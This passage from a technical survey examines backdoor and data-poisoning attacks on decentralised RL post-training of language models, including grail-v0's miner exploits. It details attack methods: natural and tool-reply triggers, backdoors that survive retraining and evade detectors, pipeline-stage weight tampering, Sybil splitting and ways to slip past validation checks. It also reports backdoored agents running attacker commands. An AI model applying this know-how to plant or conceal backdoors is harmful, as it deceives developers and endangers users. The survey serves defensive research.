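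The attacker can set the tool to return only correct answers, so a completion that calls it earns more reward on average than one that doesn't. In the formula above, $s_b$ is close to 1, while $s_0$ is the model's success rate without the tool. A very low starting rate of tool calls is enough if the batch is large. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, a batch of 4,096 rollouts contains about eight that call the tool. If one of these is the only success in its group, GRPO gives it the largest possible advantage.

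The tool's replies during training can also teach the model preferences, such as a preference for a particular brand. Zhang found that these preferences remained after deployment, even when the model made no tool calls. This is a backdoor in a looser sense than Guo and colleagues', because reward during training, rather than a phrase in a user's prompt, brings out the behaviour.

A worker has no access to the earlier fine-tuning data, but an open run usually starts from a model that someone else trained. A worker who knew of a dormant behaviour in that model could strengthen it through selective submission. If the behaviour appears in one answer out of 500, collecting eight examples to fill half of a group takes about 4,000 draws. Grail's fastest miner could generate that many in a single window, so the attack is feasible but takes a lot of computation. Seeded sampling would stop the worker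 from redrawing, but clean training could still strengthen the behaviour without the worker's help.

### Who writes the prompt

Each of these attacks requires control over a part of the training pipeline that a worker may not have.

| Work | What the attacker controls | Available to a worker who answers assigned prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Preferences between pairs of answers | No |
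| *Sequential Data Poisoning* | Fine-tuning answers and preferences | No |
| Guo and colleagues | New training prompts with reference answers | No |
| Zhang | Earlier fine-tuning data and a tool used in training | Only the tool, and only if workers choose or run their own tools |

A worker must control the prompt to use an invented trigger, one that would not otherwise occur in the data. INTELLECT-2 and grail assigned the prompts, so a worker who secretly added a trigger before generating an answer would produce hidden states that don't match the assigned prompt. The worker could get a valid proof by removing the trigger and running the finished text through the model again. But the policy would then train on the behaviour without the trigger and learn to show it everywhere, which is an ordinary poisoning attack and much easier to notice.

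Other networks could give workers more control over the problems they work on. Workers who pick from a shared list could concentrate on the problems that suit them but still couldn't insert new text. If workers could submit their own problems, they would have everything that Guo and colleagues' attack requires, so the network would need to screen new prompts as carefully as it screens completions.

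A worker that is assigned its prompts could instead use a trigger they already contain, such as a subject, a programming language or an unusually long input. It would answer most prompts honestly and submit crafted or selected completions only for those with the trigger. The false arithmetic that Blagoev and colleagues planted was close to this, because it appeared only on problems that involve certain sums.

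Ordinary features can be strong triggers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in the web text on which they pre-trained three models, then turned the models into agents that run shell commands. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, a certain kind of ordinary file path triggered the attacker's command for 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent for a string of rare characters. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the file path was part of the user's request while the rare string was in extra text next to an unrelated task. A prompt also counted as a success if any of 32 attempts ran the command, so the rate per attempt with the file path could be as low as 8 per cent.

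The trigger doesn't have to be text. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack triggered by the length of the input. Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo developed the attack, which needs as few as 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that an attacker can tie a backdoor to a specific harness, the software through which a coding agent receives its instructions.

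None of these experiments used rollouts from a worker, so how quickly a natural trigger would work in an open run is a guess. Suppose one prompt in 100 has the chosen feature and the worker supplies a tenth of the groups in batches of 256 prompts. The worker would get a suitable group about once every four steps. Guo and colleagues trained their models on 200 poisoned prompts for five epochs, or 1,000 groups. Matching that would take the worker about 3,900 steps, or about 390 if one prompt in ten has the feature. A harmless-looking habit may take fewer examples than a jailbreak because the policy hasn't been trained against it, and a worker who writes the completions doesn't have to wait for the policy to sample the behaviour. However, honest workers' rollouts on prompts with the feature would dilute the effect.

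Honest data might also help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that poisoned examples with little effect alone could create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of a similar kind. In one test, a small model trained only on poisoned data gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time, no more than before training. With a mixture that was 80 per cent clean, the rate rose to 16 per cent when the trigger was present and did not change without it. Their explanation is that the trigger always appears with the task in the poisoned data, so the model can attribute the behaviour to the task instead of the trigger. Clean examples of the task without the trigger prevent this. In an open run, honest workers would supply those clean examples, so the attacker would not have to.

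Guo and colleagues' results show a weaker version of the same pattern. In 14 of 15 comparisons, triggered success was slightly higher when clean data was added than with poisoned prompts alone. The differences were at most 3.8 points, and the runs with clean data were also longer, so contrast may have played no part.

A worker who runs the model's tools could also put an invented trigger in a tool's reply, which becomes part of the text, and then supply the behaviour without changing the assigned prompt. The hidden states would be valid for that text, so a validator would have to repeat the tool call to discover the change. The defence is for the trainer or validators to run the tools, or at least to record what the tools return.

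*Fox in the Henhouse* studies an attacker whose access is closest to that of a contributor who submits rollouts, though it tests classical reinforcement learning rather than language models. The victim trains alongside a policy from an outside supplier, and the attacker poisons the data only through that policy's legitimate interactions with the environment. The attacker has no access to the victim's weights, rewards or observations. With 3 per cent of the data corrupted, attack success peaked at over 90 per cent. This result weakens the assumption that an attacker who controls only actions is harmless.

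### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A worker's backdoor would have to survive the rest of the run and any training the developer does afterwards. The evidence on whether backdoors survive further training seems at first to conflict.

| Backdoor | Later clean training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, planted in fine-tuning (*Sequential Data Poisoning*) | PPO with a clean reward model | Over 90% | Near zero |
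| Coding agent, 4B, planted in fine-tuning (*Kerkoporta*) | 12 steps of GRPO | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Coding agent, 9B, planted in fine-tuning (*Kerkoporta*) | 22 steps of GRPO | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Shell agent, 4B, planted in pre-training (Hu and colleagues) | GRPO on shell tasks | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The difference probably comes from what the later training covers. The clean preferences in *Sequential Data Poisoning* taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the behaviour that the backdoor undid. In the other two works, the model practised ordinary programming or shell tasks without the trigger, so nothing in the rewards opposed the backdoor. *Kerkoporta* also used very few GRPO steps. *Sequential Data Poisoning* found that even when clean training suppressed the backdoor, it deactivated it more than erased it, since a modest amount of poison at the next stage brought it back.

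A backdoor planted by a worker would usually be hard for honest rollouts to remove. If the trigger is invented, honest rollouts seldom contain it, so they rarely discourage the behaviour attached to it. If the trigger occurs naturally, honest rollouts do cover the relevant prompts, but they penalise the behaviour only if it lowers the reward.

More training can also hide the signs of an attack. In *Kerkoporta*, planting the backdoor lowered the smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks from 31.0 to 24.1, a drop that might have made a developer suspicious. Twelve steps of GRPO then raised it to 35.6. The larger model's score fell from 40.9 to 35.8, and further training raised it only to 36.5.

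Training on unrelated data does not reliably remove a planted behaviour. MetaBackdoor still succeeded about 40 per cent of the time after substantial retraining on another task, according to Help Net Security. In *All-in-One* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning activated a dormant attack in Llama-3.1-8B. The attack's success rate reached 93 per cent within 100 steps on one dataset, but on another it never passed 14 per cent and then fell to zero. Both datasets were harmless, so a developer would have had little reason to expect such different results.

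### Finding a backdoor

Testing a finished model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger. At the largest size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 for a clean one. The poisoned models never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of shell requests, and they ran it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples when the trigger was removed from the attack prompts.

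Asking another language model to look for the problem hasn't worked well either. Zhang reports that standard guard models, which screen text for harmful content, did not flag the attack on tool use. Auditors based on language models reached a precision of 4.5 per cent even after their prompts were repeatedly refined, or about 21 false alarms for every correct one. If an open run evicted workers based on these flags, nearly all of them would be honest.

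Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common the attack is, so a detector that does well on other measures can still produce mostly false alarms. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted backdoors by directly editing fewer than ten neurons. Defences that examined the weights without a clean model for comparison caught 91.4 per cent of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of the clean ones. If one model in 100 had such a backdoor, fewer than one flag in 11 would be correct. These defences also look for traces of a specific kind of edit. A worker who submits rollouts never edits the weights, and a behaviour learned through many updates may not leave the same traces.

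Switching off a backdoor without finding it is no easier. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to do this in 16 models by adding a vector to the models' internal activations as they ran. A general-purpose vector from earlier work on detecting backdoored models did no better than a random one. A vector built from the trigger worked better, but a defender would have to know the trigger first.

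In an open run, the best chance to catch a worker's backdoor is before training, when the submitted rollout contains both the trigger and the behaviour. Seeded sampling applies at that stage as it does to an untriggered attack, because it checks how the worker produced the text without needing to recognise the behaviour. A judge that reads for suspicious content may miss a habit that looks innocent on its own. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that even training a test model on one worker's rollouts could fail to reveal a backdoor that forms only when the trainer mixes them with everyone else's.

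## Is a contributor of rollouts weaker than a contributor of gradients?

A contributor of rollouts is weaker than a contributor of gradients at any single step. A contributor of gradients can send any list of numbers, but the trainer computes the update from a rollout contributor's text, which limits that contributor's influence. The difference matters less over many steps, because small changes in the same direction add up. Nobody appears to have run both kinds of attack on the same language model, so the size of the difference has to be inferred from the training formulas and from experiments on other kinds of model.

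### Replacing the model in one round

In federated learning, the training data stays on the participants' own devices. In each round, a server sends the current shared model $G^t$ to $m$ of the $n$ participants. Each one trains it on local data and sends back the change in its weights. If $L_i$ is participant $i$'s new model, the server computes

$$G^{t+1}=G^t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i-G^t\right)$$

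where $\eta$ is a learning rate. Nothing in this formula limits the size of a change, and Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, exploited that with an attack called model replacement. An attacker who wants the shared model to become $X$ submits

$$L=G^t+\frac{n}{\eta}\left(X-G^t\right)$$

With 100 participants and $\eta = 1$, the server keeps a hundredth of each change, so the attacker multiplies its own change by 100 before submitting it. Late in training the honest changes roughly cancel out, so the new shared model is close to $X$.

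In the experiments, one attacker in one round raised the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100 per cent without changing its accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest participants continued training. Attackers who only poisoned their own training data and trained on it without scaling the result failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

The gap remained when attackers took part repeatedly. On an image task, an attacker controlling 1 per cent of participants did as well as a data poisoner controlling 20 per cent. On a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers reached 50 per cent backdoor accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say in their introduction that matching this would take 400 data poisoners, but in their results they give 2.5 per cent of participants, which would be about 2,000.

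The obvious defence is to shrink any change that exceeds a set length. This limits how far an attacker can scale its change, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that partial scaling still gave good backdoor accuracy. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice, because it assumes a stronger attacker.

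Some distributed reinforcement-learning systems do exchange gradients, and Blagoev and colleagues note that attacks from federated learning apply to those systems too.

### How far one token can push

A worker who submits rollouts faces a limit that comes from the policy gradient itself. The policy turns its logits $z_j$, one for each token in the vocabulary, into probabilities $\pi_j$. If the submitted token is $o$, the derivative of its log-probability is

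$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_o}{\partial z_j}=\mathbf{1}[j=o]-\pi_j$$

where the first term is 1 for the submitted token and 0 for every other. The squared length of this gradient is therefore

$$(1-\pi_o)^2+\sum_{j\neq o}\pi_j^2\ \le\ 2(1-\pi_o)^2$$

The inequality holds because the other tokens' probabilities sum to $1-\pi_o$, and the squares of positive numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. The length is therefore at most $\sqrt2\,(1-\pi_o)$, which is below $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. A token to which the policy already gives a probability of 0.9 can move the logits by at most 0.14, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can move them by up to 1.40. Checks that reject improbable tokens thus also reject the tokens with the strongest individual effect.

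The trainer multiplies each token's gradient by its advantage and importance weight, then averages over the batch. If a worker supplies a share $a$ of the tokens, the combined length of its pushes is at most

$$a\cdot w_{\max}\cdot\hat A_{\max}\cdot\sqrt2$$

The largest advantage in a group of 16 is 3.87, as calculated earlier. With a tenth of the tokens and a weight of 1, the limit is about 0.55. A worker who supplies whole groups of equally long completions faces a lower limit, about 0.14, because GRPO scales the advantages so that their squares average 1, which keeps their average absolute value at or below 1. An honest worker with half of its answers correct has the same limit, so an attacker can choose the direction of its contribution but can't exceed that size by being dishonest.

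The limit applies to the push on the logits. The chain rule turns this into a push on the weights by multiplying it by a matrix of derivatives, which describes how each logit responds to each weight. Deep networks have no universal limit on how much this matrix can amplify the push. A worker could look for text where the amplification is large, but it can't change the matrix or multiply the result by 100.

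All of this depends on the trainer controlling the multipliers. If workers report their own token probabilities and the trainer doesn't cap the ratio, $w_{\max}$ has no limit, and a rollout worker regains some of the freedom to scale that a gradient contributor has.

### Small pushes in a chosen direction

An attacker can still do harm when the size of each update is limited. Suppose a policy gives the first token of an unwanted phrase a probability of 1 per cent, which is log-odds of −4.6. If a worker's rollouts raise the log-odds by 0.05 at every step, the token reaches a probability of 50 per cent after 92 steps. A gradient contributor could multiply its update by 92 and reach the same probability in about one step. Both attacks have the same result provided that honest rollouts don't lower the phrase's probability again, and they are unlikely to if the phrase doesn't affect the reward.

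A worker that submits rollouts chooses the direction of the update through their text. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, it can only push the policy towards some completions and away from others, whereas a worker that submits gradients can send any vector. The restriction still allows the worker to teach the policy a habit, since that requires only a contrast between answers with the habit and answers without it.

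The worker doesn't need the answer key to make its chosen completions succeed. In a further test by Blagoev and colleagues, attackers without the key sampled several solutions and adopted the most common answer. The phrase and length attacks worked about as well as before.

The optimiser may also help a patient attacker. Many trainers, including the one in those experiments, use Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so the size of a step depends mostly on the learning rate. For weights that honest rollouts seldom affect, a small but consistent push from the attacker could cause most of the change. This follows from how Adam works, but no experiment on rollouts has measured it.

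### Turning a gradient into data

*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that a gradient contributor can reproduce any data poisoning attack by training on the poisoned data and sending the resulting gradient. It is harder to tell whether a data contributor can reproduce every gradient attack.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some simple models, data poisoning can match a gradient attack. (A Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way.) The paper studied personalised federated learning, where each user has a local model and a penalty pulls it towards a shared one. A gradient attack can move the shared model to a given target if and only if some dataset can move it arbitrarily close to that target.

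The proof has two parts. It first replaces the gradient attack with a fixed local model that exerts the same pull on the shared one. It then builds a dataset by labelling many inputs with that model, until the attacker's local training reproduces it. The theorem requires four main conditions:

- The loss is convex, so that it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck.
- A user who supplies enough data consistent with some model will recover that model.
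- The learning rate is constant.
- The attacker's gradients settle down to a fixed value.

In a test on handwritten digits, the attacker converted its gradient attack into about 2,000 crafted images, compared with 60,000 honest ones. For linear regression, one data point is enough to replace the gradient attack, but its size grows with the number of users, so a basic outlier check could catch it. The attacker can get the same effect with a larger number of ordinary-looking points.

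Under the theorem, the two attackers are equally strong, but neither is necessarily very strong. When Farhadkhani and colleagues changed the penalty to put a fixed cap on each user's pull on the shared model, their gradient attack on the digits failed. The limit on a rollout's push is similar, but it applies to each token instead of each user.

Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks generally don't meet the second condition. Swapping two neurons gives different weights but the same function, so there is no single model to recover. The theory still covers an attacker who wants to change only the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed.

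The equivalence doesn't carry over to policy gradients as a theorem, because a GRPO run is further from these conditions. Its objective isn't convex, and the trainer normally discards rollouts after a few updates, so the policy never settles at the minimum of the loss on a fixed dataset. A contributor who sends more text in a preferred style also isn't guaranteed that the policy will adopt it, because GRPO reinforces only answers that score above their group's mean.

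In one respect, though, a rollout worker is closer to a gradient attacker than most data poisoners are. It receives new weights during the run and can choose new text in response, while someone who poisons a fixed dataset has to choose all the data in advance. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) gave a data poisoner this ability in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. At every step, their attacker computed a harmful gradient, then searched for images whose gradient would resemble it. The attacker knew the weights and the training method but couldn't see the honest batch, so it estimated the honest gradient from similar data of its own.

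The attack aimed to ruin a small image classifier with ten classes, where random guessing scores 10 per cent. With plain gradient descent and 1 per cent of the data poisoned, three of four training runs diverged. With Adam, the gap between gradients and data was wide:

| Attacker's share, with Adam | Best accuracy, malicious gradients | Best accuracy, malicious images | Epochs to best accuracy, malicious images |
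|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 67.1 | 4 |
| 1% | 9.9–10.2 | 66.3–66.4 | 5–6 |
| 20% | 10.0–10.2 | 61.2–62.5 | 17–34 |

The ranges cover three versions of each attack. Malicious gradients reduced the model to guessing at every share, while malicious images mostly slowed it down.

Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the difference to limits on the gradients that data can produce. An image in their dataset has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical network has weights, and many gradients don't correspond to any image. The attack also weakened as they restricted which images the attacker could use. Text is probably harder to optimise than images, because a worker can't adjust a token slightly, and plausibility checks further limit the worker's choices. Seeded sampling would limit them almost to a single completion. But the attacks in their study tried to destroy accuracy, which requires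 a larger disturbance than planting a habit, so the results probably understate how well an attacker could use data to plant one.

### Agents that send gradients or policies

In federated reinforcement learning, each agent generates its own trajectories, computes a gradient from them and sends only the gradient. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that still learns when fewer than half of the agents send arbitrary vectors instead of gradients.

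Their server looks for gradients that lie close to more than half of the others and picks the one nearest to the average of that cluster. It then discards every gradient that is too far from this reference. The threshold depends on $\sigma$, the largest distance between one trajectory's gradient and the true gradient. An attacker can still get a vector through, but only if it lies within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, each of $K$ agents needs a number of trajectories on the order of

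$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}K^{2/3}}+\frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\epsilon^{5/3}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of attackers. The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second doesn't, so recruiting more agents can't make up for a constant share of attackers.

The experiments used ten agents, three of them faulty, on control tasks such as making a simulated animal run. Some faulty agents sent random vectors, and others reversed and enlarged their true gradients. A third set ignored the policy, acted at random, and computed their gradients from the corrupted trajectories. On the running task, these random actors stopped two unfiltered methods from learning at all. Bad trajectories alone can do serious damage, even when the gradients are computed correctly from them. With the filter, training went about as well as with ten honest agents. Attackers who knew the filter and kept their submissions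 just inside its limit slowed learning only slightly.

This guarantee concerns how well the policy learns its task, but a backdoor can leave task performance intact. An attacker who stays within $3\sigma$ at every step can still introduce a small, consistent bias. Jordan and Fan (2024) later removed the need for a trusted server in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, but they also aimed to protect convergence.

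Agents can also share whole policies. In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024) split a backdoor among several malicious agents, each of which hides one fragment in its policy. Honest agents average the policies they receive, which assembles the whole backdoor. In a maze demonstration, each of two attackers learned to avoid half of an imaginary obstacle. Both still took a short route, so neither policy looked unusual, but an honest agent that learned from both avoided the short route. In two Atari games, the split attack lowered scores about as much as the undivided attack from *TrojDRL*.

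The guarantee in the title is weak. It limits the distance between the assembled policy and the intended one to $2LB$, where $L$ measures how sharply the policy reacts to changes in the state and $B$ limits the size of the states. The distance between two sets of action probabilities can never exceed 2, so the bound adds no information when $LB$ is 1 or more. The experiments also report game scores rather than how often a detector missed the fragments.

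Rollout workers might likewise divide a behaviour among several Sybil identities so that no single account's submissions look strange. A trainer that checks each worker separately could miss the pattern, though no published experiment has tried this with rollouts.

### Holding part of the model

An attacker who holds some of the weights has even more direct access. In pipeline parallelism, several machines each hold a consecutive set of a model's layers and pass intermediate results to one another. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* describes an attack by the machine that held the second of four sets of layers in a 1-billion-parameter language model. This machine saw neither the text of the prompts nor the model's final output.

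Before the run, the attacker trained a backdoor into that one stage of a public copy of the model, keeping the other three stages frozen. During the shared training, the attacker gradually added the resulting change to its own weights. The model then answered 94 per cent of unsafe requests when the trigger was present, compared with about 20 per cent after training without an attack. The loss on held-out data hardly changed, so a trainer monitoring it would not have noticed the attack.

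Adding the change gradually also helped it survive later safety training, which erased a backdoor inserted all at once but left the gradual version working on about 60 per cent of unsafe requests. The paper argues that the attack would work in reinforcement learning as well as in fine-tuning, but doesn't test it there. The attacker has to know the starting model and which of its layers they will hold, or else prepare a change for every possible stage.

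A rollout worker can teach the policy a behaviour only if that behaviour earns reward and the trainer reinforces it. A contributor that holds a stage needs neither, and checks on text and rewards don't apply to it.

### What a validator can inspect

The strongest argument for accepting rollouts instead of gradients is that a validator can read, rescore and replay them.

A gradient contains millions or billions of numbers with no readable meaning. To verify one, a validator needs the data behind it and has to repeat the full calculation. In federated learning, the validator usually can't get the data because the system is designed to keep it private. Some systems also use secure aggregation, which hides each participant's update from the server and reveals only the sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that this makes their attack easier, because the server can't tell who sent a malicious update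 or whether there was one.

Comparing gradients helps detect harmful ones only if the honest ones are similar. Participants in federated learning have different data, so their updates vary widely, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained malicious models to stay within the normal range. Bouaziz and colleagues found the same weakness when the harmful gradients came from poisoned data. In one attack, poisoned images made up 1 per cent of the batch, and Multi-Krum, a filter that keeps the gradients closest to their neighbours, accepted 92 per cent of the poisoned images.

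Farhadkhani and colleagues argue, however, that poisoned data can be harder to catch than a poisoned gradient. An attacker who keeps adjusting gradients in response to the training may look suspicious, but one who poisons data can open their records, prove that they did every calculation correctly and insist that the data reflects their honest views. This argument is about content moderation, where there may be no right answer. With a verifiable reward, the trainer can check whether an answer is correct, but not whether a worker deliberately chose its style. The worker could claim that the model happened to write that way, and without seeded sampling the trainer couldn't disprove it.

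Reading the text does not reliably catch tampering either. In Blagoev and colleagues' tests, a judge model with 32 billion parameters accepted 96 per cent of honest mathematical solutions, but also 37 per cent of completions with the planted phrase, which was irrelevant to the problem. A judge with 14 billion parameters accepted only 3.75 per cent of completions with the phrase, but rejected far more honest solutions.

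Blagoev and colleagues rejected filters that look for unusual rollouts because such filters can discard the rare successes that a run needs. If the policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of groups of 16 contain a correct answer, usually just one. A filter that removes that answer as an outlier leaves the group with no training signal.

The filter designed by Fan and colleagues would face the same problem in a run with rare successes. Its threshold has to be wide enough to admit the gradient from a lucky success, but a wider threshold also lets attackers' gradients deviate further without being rejected. Averaging many rollouts per worker before comparing workers would reduce the problem, since one success would move the average less. Replaying a rollout avoids the problem because it checks whether the worker followed the rules, not whether the result is typical.

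The table compares the four kinds of access. The speeds come from different models and tasks, so they indicate only rough scale.

| What the attacker supplies | Limit on one step | Speed of the attack | Evidence | Available checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Share of tokens × weight cap × largest advantage × $\sqrt2$, measured on the logits | About 40 iterations for a planted phrase | Language models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (Blagoev and colleagues) | Rescoring, token probabilities, replay with an assigned seed, a judge model |
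| Gradients or weight changes | None, unless the server sets one | One round | Image classifiers and word predictors (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | Length limits and comparison with other updates, if the server can see them |
| Whole policies | The attacker's share of the average | No comparable figure | Two Atari games (Gao and colleagues) | Comparison with other policies, which fragments may evade |
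| One stage of the model | None in the tested system | One fine-tuning run | A language model with 1 billion parameters (*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*) | No tested countermeasure; later safety training helps only partly |

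## How do workers game networks that pay in tokens?

A worker in a token-paid network tries to earn as much as possible for as little computing as possible. If it submits $n$ valid rollouts, its profit is

$$R(n)-k\,n$$

where $R(n)$ is the payment and $k$ is the computing cost of one rollout. The quality of the policy doesn't appear in this formula. A worker who cares only about profit will therefore take any shortcut that lowers $k$ and still passes the checks. Such shortcuts can distort the policy without anyone intending it, because text that is cheap to produce differs from what the policy would have written.

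The best evidence comes from grail-v0, which paid its miners through Bittensor. Fortune (2025) describes Bittensor as an attempt to apply the mechanics of Bitcoin mining to AI. The network consists of subnets, each with its own task and rule for scoring miners, and Grail was subnet 81.

### Roles and timing in grail-v0

Grail's miners, validators and central trainer exchange files through shared cloud storage, and the validators set the weights that determine pay. Work is divided into windows of 30 blocks on Bittensor's chain, or about six minutes. In each window, miners download the latest checkpoint, generate rollouts with proofs and upload them. In the next window, validators check those rollouts while the trainer is already learning from them.

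Validators confirm that each prompt is the assigned one and recompute the reward, so a miner can't easily choose its problems or inflate its scores. They check only some miners and some of each miner's rollouts to save compute. Pay depends on how many valid rollouts a miner submits in a window, not on how much the policy learns from them. A miner with fixed hardware can therefore earn more by making each rollout shorter or using less compute to generate it.

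### Two exploits that passed the proof

In its early deployment of grail, Templar Research saw some miners let a smaller model write the completion, a step called decoding, and then run the correct model once over the finished text to obtain the hidden states for the proof. This was one of two shortcuts miners used, and Ong and colleagues had described it as a possibility when they introduced TOPLOC.

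Other miners changed the first few tokens of a completion to leak the answer or insert a shortcut. The training problems came from MATH, a public dataset, so the answers were easy to find. Templar Research doesn't explain why miners did this, but they may have wanted to submit more rollouts because they were paid for each one. A model that starts from the answer needs fewer tokens to finish, so the miner can submit more completions in the same six minutes.

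According to Templar Research, this made completion lengths collapse. Its post gives no figures and doesn't make clear whether only the altered completions became shorter or the policy itself learned to write short answers. The policy probably learned to do so to some extent, since GRPO reinforces whatever appears in correct completions.

Grail's proof did not detect either exploit, though it would have been very hard to forge. Validators challenge 16 token positions, and for each one the miner must supply a four-byte fingerprint of the 32 largest hidden-state entries. Templar Research calculates that a random guess would pass at one position 0.16 per cent of the time, and that passing at all 16 would be as hard as guessing a 148-bit key. The 148-bit figure is probably too high, because the fingerprint is a sum of many random terms and so falls near zero more often than at the extremes. For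 a forger who always guessed zero, the difficulty would be equivalent to a key of about 100 bits at most, which is still far too hard to guess.

The miners didn't need to forge anything, because the correct model did process the text they submitted, and the proof doesn't cover who wrote it.

### Checking the probability profile

Grail responded by checking the tokens themselves, using the probabilities that the correct model gives them, as INTELLECT-2 did. Templar Research tried several summaries of these probabilities, including skewness and kurtosis, but most were too noisy. The 10th percentile, the value below which a tenth of the probabilities fall, was the most reliable. The median also helped in harder cases.

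The validator calculates these figures for the whole completion and again for its opening. If a miner replaces five tokens at the start of a 500-token completion, those tokens make up only 1 per cent of the whole and barely change its 10th percentile. But they make up 12.5 per cent of a 40-token opening, so they pull the opening's 10th percentile down to their own level.

A miner that fails the hidden-state proof gets an immediate ban of about two hours, because Templar Research found essentially no false positives for it. The probability check sometimes flags honest rollouts, since some prompts produce unusual text, so a miner gets the same ban only if a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts fail that check in one window.

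This tolerance protects honest miners, but any rule that allows occasional failures also lets dishonest miners cheat occasionally. Templar Research doesn't publish its thresholds, so suppose that the check flags 5 per cent of honest rollouts, and that the validator samples 20 of a miner's rollouts per window and bans the miner if six or more fail. An honest miner sampled in every window would be banned by mistake about once every 13 days. A miner who tampered with one rollout in ten would be banned in only about 6 per cent of the windows in which it was sampled, even if the check flagged every altered rollout.

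A short ban also deters some miners much more than others. Two hours is 20 windows. Let $P$ be an honest miner's profit per window, $s$ the amount that cheating saves, and $d$ the chance of being caught in each window. A cheater works for $1/d$ windows on average and then sits out 20, so its average profit is

$$\frac{P+s}{1+20d}$$

A miner caught cheating is banned for 20 windows, so cheating pays when $s>20\,d\,P$, where $s$ is the saving per window from cheating, $d$ is the chance of being caught in a window and $P$ is an honest miner's profit per window. Suppose a miner earns 1.00 per window, spends 0.60 on computing and can halve that cost by cheating. Honesty is then more profitable if the chance of being caught is above 3.75 per cent. If the miner spends 0.95 instead, the chance has to be above 47.5 per cent, because a miner with almost no profit loses little during a ban. Competition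 tends to shrink profits, so the ban would deter miners less as the network matured. This calculation assumes that a miner regains its former position as soon as the ban ends.

Templar Research acknowledges that some attacks remain possible and mentions speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Done properly, this is a legitimate way to save time, because the output has the same distribution as text from the large model alone. A miner who accepts drafts too readily would save more time but shift that distribution towards the small model's.

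Templar Research hopes to borrow from LOGIC, a verification method from a company that runs a paid inference network. Singh (2025) explains in *LOGIC* that the worker reports the most likely next tokens and their probabilities at each position, and a verifier recomputes them at a few random positions. A statistical test then compares the two sets of numbers, with a pass mark of 0.95. In the company's own tests, honest machines running a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored above 0.999. Machines running a 1-billion-parameter model instead scored about 0.006, and those running a compressed version of the correct model scored about 0.150.

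Those tests don't cover what grail's miners did. In them, the dishonest machines apparently reported probabilities from the model they had really used. A miner who runs the finished text through the correct model can report that model's probabilities and should pass. Grail's check is harder to evade this way because it measures how likely the chosen tokens were, and a miner would have to change the text to improve those numbers.

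### Training before validation

Because grail's trainer doesn't wait for validation, it relies on the weights that validators gave each miner for throughput and reliability in earlier windows. In the reported run, the trainer made about 320 updates over 100 windows, so a trusted miner who began to cheat and was caught at the first check could still affect about three updates.

Templar Research reports that learning stayed stable after a bad window. That doesn't rule out a planted behaviour, but one window is probably too short to plant one from scratch. The phrase attack by Blagoev and colleagues took about 40 iterations, with the attacker supplying a quarter of the completions throughout. However, a miner can return after a ban, and if it regained trust immediately, it could cheat in one window out of 21, or about 15 updates over the whole run. Templar Research doesn't specify how long a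 miner needs to regain trust, and it doesn't describe any step that undoes the updates made from bad rollouts.

Waiting for validation would close this gap but make the data older. Grail's rollouts could already be up to eight steps old, and waiting one more window would add about three. Alternatively, the trainer could save a checkpoint before each window and return to it if a miner who supplied much of the data later failed a check. The trainer would then have to train again on the honest miners' rollouts from that window, which takes less compute than generating them again.

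The one-window limit applies only to cheating that validators detect. A miner who withheld genuine samples to favour a style would pass every check and could continue for the whole run.

### Payment by the fourth power

Grail's payment rule raises each miner's share of the rollouts to the fourth power. If miner $i$ submits $c_i$ valid rollouts, its raw score is

$$w_i=\left(\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\right)^4$$

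and its pay is proportional to that score. A miner with 20 per cent of the rollouts has a raw score of 0.0016. If it splits into two identities with 10 per cent each, each scores 0.0001, and the total of 0.0002 is an eighth of what it was. Splitting into $m$ equal identities divides the raw score by $m^3$.

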